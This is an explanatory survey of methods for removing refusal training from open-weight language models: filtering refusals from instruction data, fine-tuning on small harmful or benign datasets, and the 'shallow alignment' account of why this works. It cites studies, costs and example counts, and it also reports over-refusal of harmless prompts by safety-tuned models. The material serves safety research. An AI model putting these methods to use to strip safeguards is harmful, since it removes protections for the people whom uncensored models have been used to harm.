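# Removing refusals from open-weight language models: filtered training data, weight edits and attempts at tamper resistance

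## How open models learn to refuse, and how removal is measured

The developers of open-weight language models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change the models. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The chat versions of most of these models learn during training to decline requests that their developers consider harmful. Anyone with a copy can remove that behaviour by further training or by editing the weights, and many people do. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Hobbyists usually call models with their refusals removed "uncensored".

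### What publishing the weights allows

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next, and training adjusts them. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 61 gigabytes, and according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, so a good laptop can run it.

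Most people use language models through an online service, where the weights stay on the company's servers and only text goes back and forth. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the host monitor use, limit how fast anyone can send requests, cut off abusive customers, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the host can do none of this for that copy.

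Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. Casper and colleagues note that people were soon downloading it more than three million times a month. OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away, and that the company could not add protections or revoke access afterwards. Sites that host model files can still take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though not to a motivated person who has kept a copy or finds one elsewhere.

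A hosted service can also run separate software alongside its model, such as a classifier that reads each request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. Someone who runs the model at home can leave the classifier out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats external filters on open models as trivial to disable. The remaining safeguards are those the developer has trained into the weights, which for most chat models are mainly refusals.

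The same freedom has large benefits. People adapt open models to languages that companies neglect, keep medical or legal data on their own machines, and study how models work internally. Open models are also capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best of them less than a year behind the best closed models.

### From base model to an assistant that refuses

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and its weights are adjusted to predict each token from those before it. This takes weeks or months and uses most of the computing budget; gpt-oss-120b needed 2.1 million processor-hours. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, as a web page might.

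To turn a base model into an assistant, developers train it on instruction data, pairs of requests and model answers. The objective stays the same as in pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this step, supervised fine-tuning, as training on such pairs with a next-token-prediction loss. In its usual form the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *x* is the request, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the example answer, and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to that token. The loss falls as the model comes to find the example answer more likely.

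Models learn to refuse through the same formula. Suppose the instruction data pairs the request "Help me guess my flatmate's email password" with the answer "Sorry, I can't help you get into someone else's account. If you need something from it, ask them." The training procedure treats this answer as a string of tokens to predict, just as it would treat a recipe for poached eggs. Training on the pair makes an apology more likely after that request and, if there are enough similar pairs, after requests that resemble it. The developer does not install a list of banned subjects or a filter that the request must pass. Hartford, who makes edited models, likewise explains in *Uncensored Models* (2023) that a model learns from such pairs when to refuse and how to word the refusal.

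A model can learn to refuse from relatively few examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made a model substantially safer by adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of its instruction data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models, which had no safety training, on 1,024 ordinary prompt-response pairs and 256 safety examples. When the safety examples opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, the resulting Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 2% of the requests in two sets of harmful prompts.

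The model also refused many harmless requests. On two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it gave a proper answer only about 40% of the time. For example, it declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, citing safety. Kim and Kim traced part of this to the wording of the training examples. They chose five risky words, including "shoot" and "steal", and trained one version of the model for each. In each version, only the examples containing the chosen word, about 51 of the 256, opened with a stock refusal, while the rest gave only reasons. They then tested every version on harmless questions containing each of the five words. The model answered 88% of the "shoot" questions when trained without any stock refusals, and 72% when the "shoot" examples had them. Versions trained with stock refusals on the other words stayed at 88% or above. There were only 50 questions per word, so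 the drop amounts to eight answers, and the effect was less specific for "money", where compliance fell in all five versions. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the model had learned partly from surface features of the request, and it fits the view of refusal as an ordinary learned response.

Safety training includes preference training as well as teaching by example. In preference training, developers show the model two answers to the same request, one chosen and one rejected, and adjust the weights to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the other. For a harmful request, the chosen answer would be the refusal. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

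Most companies do not publish their training data, but the data for Olmo 3, a fully open model, is public. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists safety datasets that supplied about 110,000 of the 2.15 million instruction examples for the standard chat version, or 5%, and about 27,000 of the 260,000 preference pairs, or 10%. These may not all be refusals. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 92.1 out of 100 on the developers' safety tests after instruction training, 88.9 after preference training and 89.5 at the end, so the instruction examples had already taught the model the behavior these tests measure. Preference training was mainly meant to improve the general quality of answers, and many of its pairs contrasted a strong model's answer with a weak model's.

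When the pairs do concern safety, the effect can be large. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse in three ways: with plain examples, with examples that include written reasoning before the verdict, and with preference training. They then tested the models on 420 harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised (such as by a simple cipher or by removing the vowels), and 250 harmless prompts that look harmful.

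| Share of prompts, % | Base model | Examples | Reasoned examples | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: harmless prompts refused | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B: harmful answers | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B: harmless prompts refused | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B: harmful answers | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
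| Qwen3-8B: harmless prompts refused | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

These are not plain refusal rates because of the disguised requests. The preference runs also used a different set of training prompts, so their results may not be due to the method alone. The first column shows that, before safety training, the base models gave harmful answers to between a third and nearly three quarters of the prompts. They also refused some prompts, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which base models declined some harmful instructions. Safety training therefore builds on a weak existing tendency to refuse.

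### The residual stream

All these stages act on the same set of weights, and some methods of removing refusals depend on how the model uses those weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In gpt-oss-120b, each token's vector has 2,880 numbers and passes through 36 layers.

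In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified, a layer that receives the vector *x* makes two additions:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x' = \tilde{x} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x})$$

The attention part, Attn, brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Layers can pass information upward only by writing to the stream, so whatever the model computes about the request must reach this vector through the stream if it is to make the next word "Sorry". A researcher with the weights can read the stream at any layer and change what each layer writes to it.

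### Refusing, complying and doing harm competently

Suppose someone alters a chat model and repeats the request about the flatmate's password. The model might still refuse. It might write three paragraphs on why passwords matter, without refusing or helping. It might agree but offer useless guesses. Or it might give advice that works. A researcher who counts only refusals will group the last three responses together, although only the last gives the person what they wanted.

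The refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, is the easiest measure to take. Arditi and colleagues search each answer for stock phrases of apology and count any match as a refusal. They acknowledge that this detects memorised refusals but does not show whether the other answers are coherent or harmful. The search can also miss refusals. When Kim and Kim trained models on reasons without stock phrases, the models turned down a request about blowing up a house by calling it illegal and dangerous, without apologising.

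Researchers therefore also use a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the answer and labels the answer. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a model built to classify text as safe or unsafe, and reported a score based on its labels separately from the refusal score. Judges also make mistakes, so careful studies check their labels against those of people. The judge in Kim and Kim's tests of harmless questions agreed well with human raters (kappa 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

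A yes-or-no verdict still gives a vague answer the same credit as an expert one. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ran into this when they tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. The full answers turned out to be mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their remedy was a graded score:

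$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, as does a willing answer with no content. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for conviction scores 0.375. Compared with the median ratings of five human labellers on 1,361 answers, this score was almost unbiased, while phrase matching overstated success by nearly half the scale. Few of the trick prompts Souly and colleagues tried worked on the other models, so they had to include Dolphin, an edited model, to get enough harmful answers for the comparison. Dolphin often gave high-quality harmful answers, which is harmful compliance in the full sense. A high score on a graded test is better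 evidence of such compliance than a low refusal rate.

Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so even a perfect graded score shows only that a model will help, and little about whether it could help with something difficult. Researchers use capability tests to measure that. Some are general, such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which researchers run before and after removing refusals to see whether the change has damaged the model. Others test dangerous skills directly. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy as an attacker might and tested its abilities in biology and hacking, because it would have learned little from the released version's refusals about what a determined user could extract.

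A model's capabilities after its refusals are removed depend mostly on pretraining. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at that stage, and that developers find it hard to remove later. Safety training teaches a model to withhold answers but usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a model without refusals can usually still draw on what it knows about a dangerous subject unless the developer kept that subject out of the pretraining data.

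People remove refusals in three main ways. The first, refusal filtering, is to delete the refusals from a set of instruction data and train a base model on the rest, as Hartford did. The second is to fine-tune a finished chat model on a small dataset until it stops refusing. The third, abliteration, is to edit the weights directly so that the model can no longer express its refusal direction. This is the direction in the residual stream along which activations on harmful and harmless requests differ on average.

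## Retraining on instruction data with the refusals taken out

The first popular method of removing refusals dates from the spring of 2023. Meta had released LLaMA, a family of base models, that February, and university groups and hobbyists began turning it into assistants like ChatGPT. They collected the tens of thousands of example answers they needed from ChatGPT, and the collections included its refusals. Eric Hartford deleted the refusals from one of these collections and trained LLaMA again on the rest.

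### How open assistants inherited ChatGPT's refusals

The developers of WizardLM, one of these assistants, had a language model rewrite simple instructions step by step into harder ones. They used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and ended up with 70,000 pairs of instructions and answers, according to Willison (2023) in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*. Another assistant, Vicuna, learned from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on those conversations picked up some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and that Vicuna declines to explain how to kill someone.

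Hartford compares the process to a big brother teaching a little brother, and gives an example from the WizardLM data. In it, the user pretends to be a spy and asks for help hiding the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of a list of quotations about success. The request is a word puzzle, but the recorded answer declines to help with espionage. Training a base model on this pair makes it a little more likely to refuse word puzzles about spies, even if nobody who built WizardLM wanted that.

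### What went in and what came out

Other people had already written a script to clean the Vicuna data, and Hartford adapted it to WizardLM. The script searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals and moralising, and dropped the whole pair if it found one. Hartford then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on the remaining pairs, following the WizardLM developers' own procedure as closely as possible. Willison compared the two datasets and counted what had gone:

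| | Pairs | File size |
|---|---|---|
| Original WizardLM data | 70,000 | 130 MB |
| Deleted | 15,026 | 34 MB |
| Kept | 54,974 | 95 MB |

The script removed 21.5% of the pairs, and Hartford named the filtered file "unfiltered". The deleted pairs were longer, at about 2.3 kilobytes each compared with 1.7 for those kept. We would expect this from a phrase search, since a longer answer is more likely to contain a listed phrase, whatever its topic.

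Training took about 26 hours on one rented machine with four A100 graphics processors, or 104 processor-hours. Pretraining gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model, took about 20,000 times as many. If the machine cost $15 an hour, the run would have cost about $390.

The result was WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, and Hartford made larger versions in the same way. Hartford suggests testing the 7B model by asking it for an obscene insult, which ChatGPT refused to supply. Hartford describes the model as "much more compliant" but reports no refusal rate before or after the filtering.

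### Why deletion is enough

Call the 54,974 kept pairs *A* and the 15,026 deleted pairs *R*. The gradient of the training loss, which determines how training changes the weights, is a sum over all the pairs:

$$\nabla L = \sum_{i \in A} \nabla L_i + \sum_{j \in R} \nabla L_j$$

Almost all of the push towards ChatGPT's refusals comes from the second sum. Without *R*, that sum disappears, and every remaining pair shows an assistant trying to do what the user asked. The model learns to do the same for requests it has never seen, including harmful ones, without needing harmful answers in its training data. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of edited models in cybercrime, therefore distinguishes this "de-aligned" training from "toxic" training, which uses harmful answers as examples.

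Refusal filtering has to start from the base model, because a finished chat model has already been trained on refusals and leaving them out of further training does not remove their effect. Someone who has only the chat model must overwrite what it has learned, which is a different procedure. Refusal filtering therefore needs both the base weights and the instruction data from the developer.

Bianchi and colleagues in effect ran a controlled version of the experiment. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, varying the number of safety examples mixed in, most of which were refusals. With none, they read the model's first 50 answers to a set of malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe. They then tried 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000. Harmfulness began to fall at 100, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially.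 With 2,000, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Its scores on general tests hardly changed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it scored 79.7 with no safety examples and 79.3 with 2,000.

These results suggest that a filter has to be thorough. One hundred examples in 20,000 is half a percent, which would be about 275 pairs in Hartford's filtered data. If the original data contained 10,000 true refusals, a filter that caught 97% of them would leave 300, which might be enough to make the model noticeably safer. Bianchi and colleagues did not vary the amount of ordinary data, so the absolute number of refusals may matter more than their share, but the conclusion is much the same either way. Someone who wants the refusals gone has reason to delete anything suspicious, even if that removes some good answers.

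The form of the refusal examples also matters. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained on safety examples with harmful requests phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") more often than one trained on requests phrased as instructions. Kim and Kim varied the answers, and when these gave only reasons, without a stock refusal, Llama-3.1-8B complied with just 2% and 6% of the requests in the two harmful sets. A filter that looked only for apologies would leave all of these examples in the data, and the model would go on refusing. This may be why Hartford's script also searched for moralising, though the wider search makes more mistakes.

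### What the filter gets wrong

Willison drew random samples from the 15,026 deleted pairs and quickly found some that should not have been deleted. In one, the user asked for the most frequent digit in a text but had not supplied the text, so the answer apologised and asked for it. That was the right response, and a model trained on fewer such examples may be more likely to invent an answer. The script's list also included common words that could appear in harmless answers, such as advice on a wedding toast.

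Nobody seems to have counted how many pairs were deleted by mistake. Safety datasets supply about 5% of the instruction examples for Olmo 3, and the deleted share was four times as high. ChatGPT may have refused more readily in 2023, and Hartford also meant to remove moralising, but the difference suggests that many of the deleted pairs were harmless.

The script also removes some cautions that users would have wanted. For example, an answer about a faulty gas boiler might give sound advice and then urge the reader to call an engineer. If the last sentence contains a listed phrase, the script deletes the whole answer.

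Hartford also set out to remove "biased" answers. These are much harder to find than refusals, which tend to share a vocabulary, because a slanted answer about gun control can read like any other answer. One reader asked under Hartford's post how anyone could identify bias automatically, and whether removing it would simply put Hartford's own bias in its place. The objection seems right to me, and it applies to any phrase list, because whoever writes the list decides what counts as bias. OpenAI's model also wrote the 54,974 remaining answers, so any slant it expressed without a listed phrase is still there.

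### Refusals that come from the base model

Even a model trained on perfectly filtered data would sometimes refuse, because base models also refuse. On the model card for cognitivecomputations' *WizardLM-33B-V1.0-Uncensored*, a later model in the series, Hartford writes that LLaMA has "inherent ethical beliefs", so no model is truly uncensored, and promises only that this one will be more compliant. "Beliefs" is a loose word for a base model's tendency to refuse, which later research has measured.

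In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions, and counted the answers that began with a common refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

One of the three was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the base model Hartford used. It refused about half of the harmful requests, although its training text predates ChatGPT and so cannot contain ChatGPT's refusals. Its refusals were short and blunt. Some were statements that the model did not understand or was unable to help, which Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent" refusals. A commenter on the post suggested that such sentences are simply very common on the internet. Counting phrases does not distinguish them from refusals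 on moral grounds, so the figure for LLaMA probably overstates any tendency to refuse requests because they are harmful.

The prompt also makes a large difference. According to a comment on the same post, another base model, Pythia, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain dialogue between a user and an assistant. When an introduction described the assistant as helpful and polite, Pythia refused all of them, though often incompetently. In a text about a polite assistant, a refusal is a plausible reply to a criminal request. The prompt may explain why Arditi and colleagues wrote that base models do not refuse harmful requests, even though they found the refusal direction already present in those models. They gave the models bare instructions without any surrounding dialogue.

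Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, showed that a base model's response to an unsafe request can depend heavily on the first few tokens of its answer. They gave Olmo-3-7B 200 unsafe requests and 250 similar safe ones, fixed the opening of each answer and let the model write the rest. One opening led it to refuse both kinds of request. With two other openings that differed only trivially, it gave harmful answers to 0.2% and 42.4% of the unsafe requests. Wang and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations with those for documents in its training data. The opening that led to refusals moved the activations closer to those for refusal texts, while other openings moved them towards those for written-out reasoning or for code and science. The model seems to have learned several ways of continuing a harmful request from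 different kinds of document, and the opening affects which one it follows.

The LLaMA base model refused about half of the requests in one test. After training on thousands of compliant answers, the same model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 requests that Bianchi and colleagues tested. The two tests used different requests, but the gap suggests that this training overrides most of the base model's tendency to refuse.

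Refusals may be harder to remove from newer base models. Commenters on Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out that Qwen2's developers had included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining data, and that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. Some researchers now teach refusal during pretraining on purpose. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and added these to the pretraining data. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), researchers trained base models with regular reflections on safety. Before any instruction training, attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time on an ordinary base model, and 2.9% and 1.0% of the time on two versions with the reflections. With base models like these, deleting refusals from the instruction data removes only part of the safety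 training.

### The case for uncensored models

The first of Hartford's four reasons for making these models is cultural. ChatGPT's answers reflect American popular culture, American law and what Hartford sees as a liberal bias, and Hartford argues that Republicans, Democrats, Christians and Muslims each deserve a model of their own. It is hard to see why one company in San Francisco should settle such questions for everyone. But this argument supports having many sets of rules, and refusal filtering leaves a model with almost none. It keeps ChatGPT's other answers and removes the refusals, including those that nearly every culture would endorse, such as refusals to help poison people.

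The second reason is that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. Hartford mentions novelists with murderous characters, erotic role-play, and people who are curious about bombs but don't intend to build one. A more recent paper, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this, reporting that current models refuse many legitimate military questions, particularly about violence, terrorism and weapons.

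Developers can reduce such refusals without removing all of them. When Kim and Kim's training examples named the requested act and explained what was wrong with it, Llama-3.1-8B answered 80% and 72% of the questions in the two harmless sets, up from about 40% with stock refusals. It still complied with only 4% and 5% of the harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a model on the safety of its answer rather than on how suspicious the request looks, so that it helps as far as it safely can. That should be enough for most novelists, but not for a soldier who needs the detail that a general policy withholds. The case for a specialised model seems strong there, but the case for publishing that model to everyone is weaker, since nobody can check who is using a downloaded copy.

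Hartford's third argument is ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Hartford compares the model to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife. The card for QuixiAI's *WizardLM 13B Uncensored*, another model in the series, adds guns to the list and makes the user responsible for anything the model produces. The argument has some force for private use, but Hartford also publishes the models, and many countries license drivers and gun owners because cars and guns can harm other people.

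There is evidence of such harm. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend edited models. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored models, for purposes including erotic role-play and writing malicious code. They also documented sexual material involving children among the wider abuses.

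Neither study shows how much additional harm removing the refusals caused, because neither compares these applications with similar ones built on ordinary models. Lin and colleagues' total of 11,598 uncensored models also includes some unedited ones, such as the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, which accounts for over 19 million downloads. Still, a quarter is too large a share to dismiss as the work of a few bad users, and the people affected did not agree to take any responsibility.

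Hartford's last reason is composability, the argument that building an assistant with values of your own choosing requires one with no values built in. The WizardLM 13B card suggests adding the new values with a LoRA, a small trainable add-on to the weights. This is technically plausible, since Bianchi and colleagues used LoRA for all their training. But the base model already provides the foundation Hartford asks for. A group that wants its own rules can train that model on filtered instruction data and its own safety examples together, and publish only the finished assistant. Publishing the intermediate model saves the group a day of computing but also gives everyone else an assistant with no added safeguards. I think this is the most interesting of the four arguments but the weakest defence of what Hartford released.

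### What became of the method

Hartford went on to make the Dolphin models, which are the most widely used family in the 10a Labs survey. They power 499 of the 1,643 applications, or 30%, mainly because a popular service for running models at home offers them by default. For a later Dolphin model, commissioned by a company, Hartford used fine-tuning and also edited the weights directly.

The original recipe has become harder to follow because most developers, with exceptions such as Olmo 3's, no longer release their instruction data. WizardLM's developers published all 70,000 pairs, so Hartford could repeat their training almost exactly. When the data isn't released, someone with the base weights can filter a public dataset and train on that, but the result is a different assistant, without whatever the developer's own examples, preference training and reinforcement learning added to the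 official one.

People who want the official model without its refusals therefore work on the finished weights. Some still use refusal filtering, but 10a Labs found that they had published an average of 2.1 models each, compared with 4.6 for users of an automated weight-editing program that appeared in late 2025. The program needs neither the base model nor the developer's instruction data. It accounted for more than half of new edited models in its first month, and total output rose from about 89 new models a month to about 338 in the four and a half months after its release.

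## Fine-tuning a model that already refuses

Unlike refusal filtering, fine-tuning starts from the finished chat model and trains it a little further until it stops refusing. This keeps most of what the developer's training added and takes far less data. Hartford's filtered dataset had about 55,000 pairs. Researchers have since removed most refusals from chat models with 1,000, 100 or 10 examples, and in one case with a single prompt.

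### The first demonstrations

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023 after extensive safety training. That October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained the model's 7-billion-parameter version on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They did the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. They tested both models on 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies forbid. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table counts only the answers that scored 5.

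| Harmful answers, % | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The run on Llama took five gradient steps (updates to the weights). The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned to comply in general.

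The same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that the largest model in the family was just as easy to change. LoRA makes this affordable by leaving the original weights alone. Where a layer would multiply its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, it now computes

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

and training adjusts only *A* and *B*, two thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. An add-on of rank 8 (meaning that *A* has eight rows and *B* eight columns) contains about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. The add-on is a small file that people can share separately and attach to their own copy of the model.

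Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. On their own set of 783 harmful questions, the original model refused 744 (95%) and the fine-tuned one refused 5 (0.6%). A person read all the fine-tuned model's answers to catch refusals that a phrase search would miss. The model also stopped refusing most requests that would infringe copyright, although the training data had not covered these. Its MMLU score went from 62% to 63%, so the training did no visible damage to its general knowledge. The refusal rates do not measure how good the harmful answers were. Lermen and colleagues withheld the weights and the dataset to limit misuse.

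According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing safety training took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Removing it from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with standard methods took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50.

### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on ordinary instruction data, as a business might to adapt a chat model to its needs. They used two similar datasets, Alpaca (also used in Bianchi and colleagues' experiments) and Dolly, neither of which is meant to contain anything harmful. After one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of the test requests, up from 5.5%, and Llama-2-7B-Chat to 16.1%, up from 0.3%. Fine-tuning on Dolly instead raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%.

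These effects are much weaker than those of fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, but they happen to people who aren't looking for them. Suppose a publisher fine-tunes a chat model to answer pupils' homework questions. Its staff will probably check whether the answers about photosynthesis have improved, but they may not check whether the model now helps with fraud, one of the categories in which Qi and colleagues found the largest losses. Larger training steps and smaller batches of data made the losses worse, so a careless user can do more damage than a careful one with the same data.

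Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data only partly helps. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave harmful answers to 22.1% of the requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca with 1,000 safety examples mixed in, and 500 worked about as well. Model developers may face the same problem in their own later training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models and concluded that post-training and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, may systematically weaken safety.

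### Current models

Newer models can still lose their refusals this way. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) reported large losses of safety in 16 models, 13 of them open-weight. The researchers took the samples from Alpaca and added no harmful content, but they altered the answers, and most of the effect depends on that alteration. They also trained the models on the same data with the original answers. The table gives results for six open models on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, with another model judging which answers were safe.

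| Answers judged safe, % | Before | Ordinary samples | Altered samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94 | 88 | 34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96 | 67 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 97 | 34 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 79 | 45 |
| Qwen2-7B | 99 | 75 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 77 | 66 |

Ordinary samples hardly affected two of the six models and lowered the others' scores by 21 to 29 points, although the paper's title could give the impression that any 1,000 harmless examples will work. The result also depends on the test. On Sorry-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, ordinary samples cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 79% to 35% and lowered Qwen2-7B's score more than the altered ones did. Fine-tuning on only 100 or 200 altered samples had a negligible effect.

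Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the three closed models on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, so the "1,000" in the title does not apply to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share of safe answers on AdvBench fell from 99.6% to 54.0%. Some open models also became less useful. OpenAI's gpt-oss lost much of its ability to write database queries, while the Gemma 2 models kept most of theirs. The losses were larger on harder tasks such as mathematics.

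The smallest dataset so far is a single prompt with no example answer. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used one such prompt to remove the safety training of fifteen models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including versions of gpt-oss, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The models largely kept their scores on six tests of usefulness, and on average the method removed more of the safety training than earlier methods had. In its account of the work, Microsoft (2026) reports that the prompt concerned one kind of harm, but that gpt-oss-20b became more permissive in every category of Sorry-Bench.

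*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* ranked the original gpt-oss-20b among the three safest of the 32 models it tested. Such rankings measure how the published model responds to prompts, and a high rank is evidently a poor predictor of how well its refusals will survive further training.

### Why so little training is enough

Ten examples can undo refusal training that used thousands or more. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this is possible because safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to their harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a base model usually completes the refusal after such an opening, because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to comply. When Qi and colleagues started each answer with those words, the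 Llama-2-7B base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

Safety training can achieve most of its effect by making the first few words of a refusal more likely, and the usual methods do little to change what the model writes after them. People who write example refusals do not write answers that begin by helping and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never begins a harmful answer, so the training has almost nothing to penalise later in the text.

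Some invented numbers show what follows from this. Take the request about the flatmate's email password, and suppose that every answer begins with either "Sorry" or "Sure". Suppose also that an answer beginning with "Sorry" never helps. Then

$$P(\text{help}) = P(\text{Sure}) \times P(\text{help} \mid \text{Sure})$$

| | P(Sure) | P(help after Sure) | P(help) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
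| After safety training | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Safety training has cut the chance that the model helps from about one in two to less than one in a hundred, but only by making the model less likely to begin its answer with "Sure". When an answer does begin that way, the model is as likely to help as it was before the training. Fine-tuning therefore only has to make that opening as likely as it used to be.

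The training loss also pushes hardest on that number. A token with probability *p* adds −log *p* to the loss. If a training answer begins with "Sure", to which the model assigns probability 0.01, that word adds 4.6. A later word with probability 0.80 adds 0.22. The gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token is *p* − 1, so its size is 0.99 for the first word and 0.20 for the later one.

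Qi and colleagues measured this pattern by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The losses and gradients were much larger for the first few tokens of the answer than for the rest. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The later part of the answer had little protection even before fine-tuning. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the unmodified chat model went on to produce harmful text 42.1% of the time.

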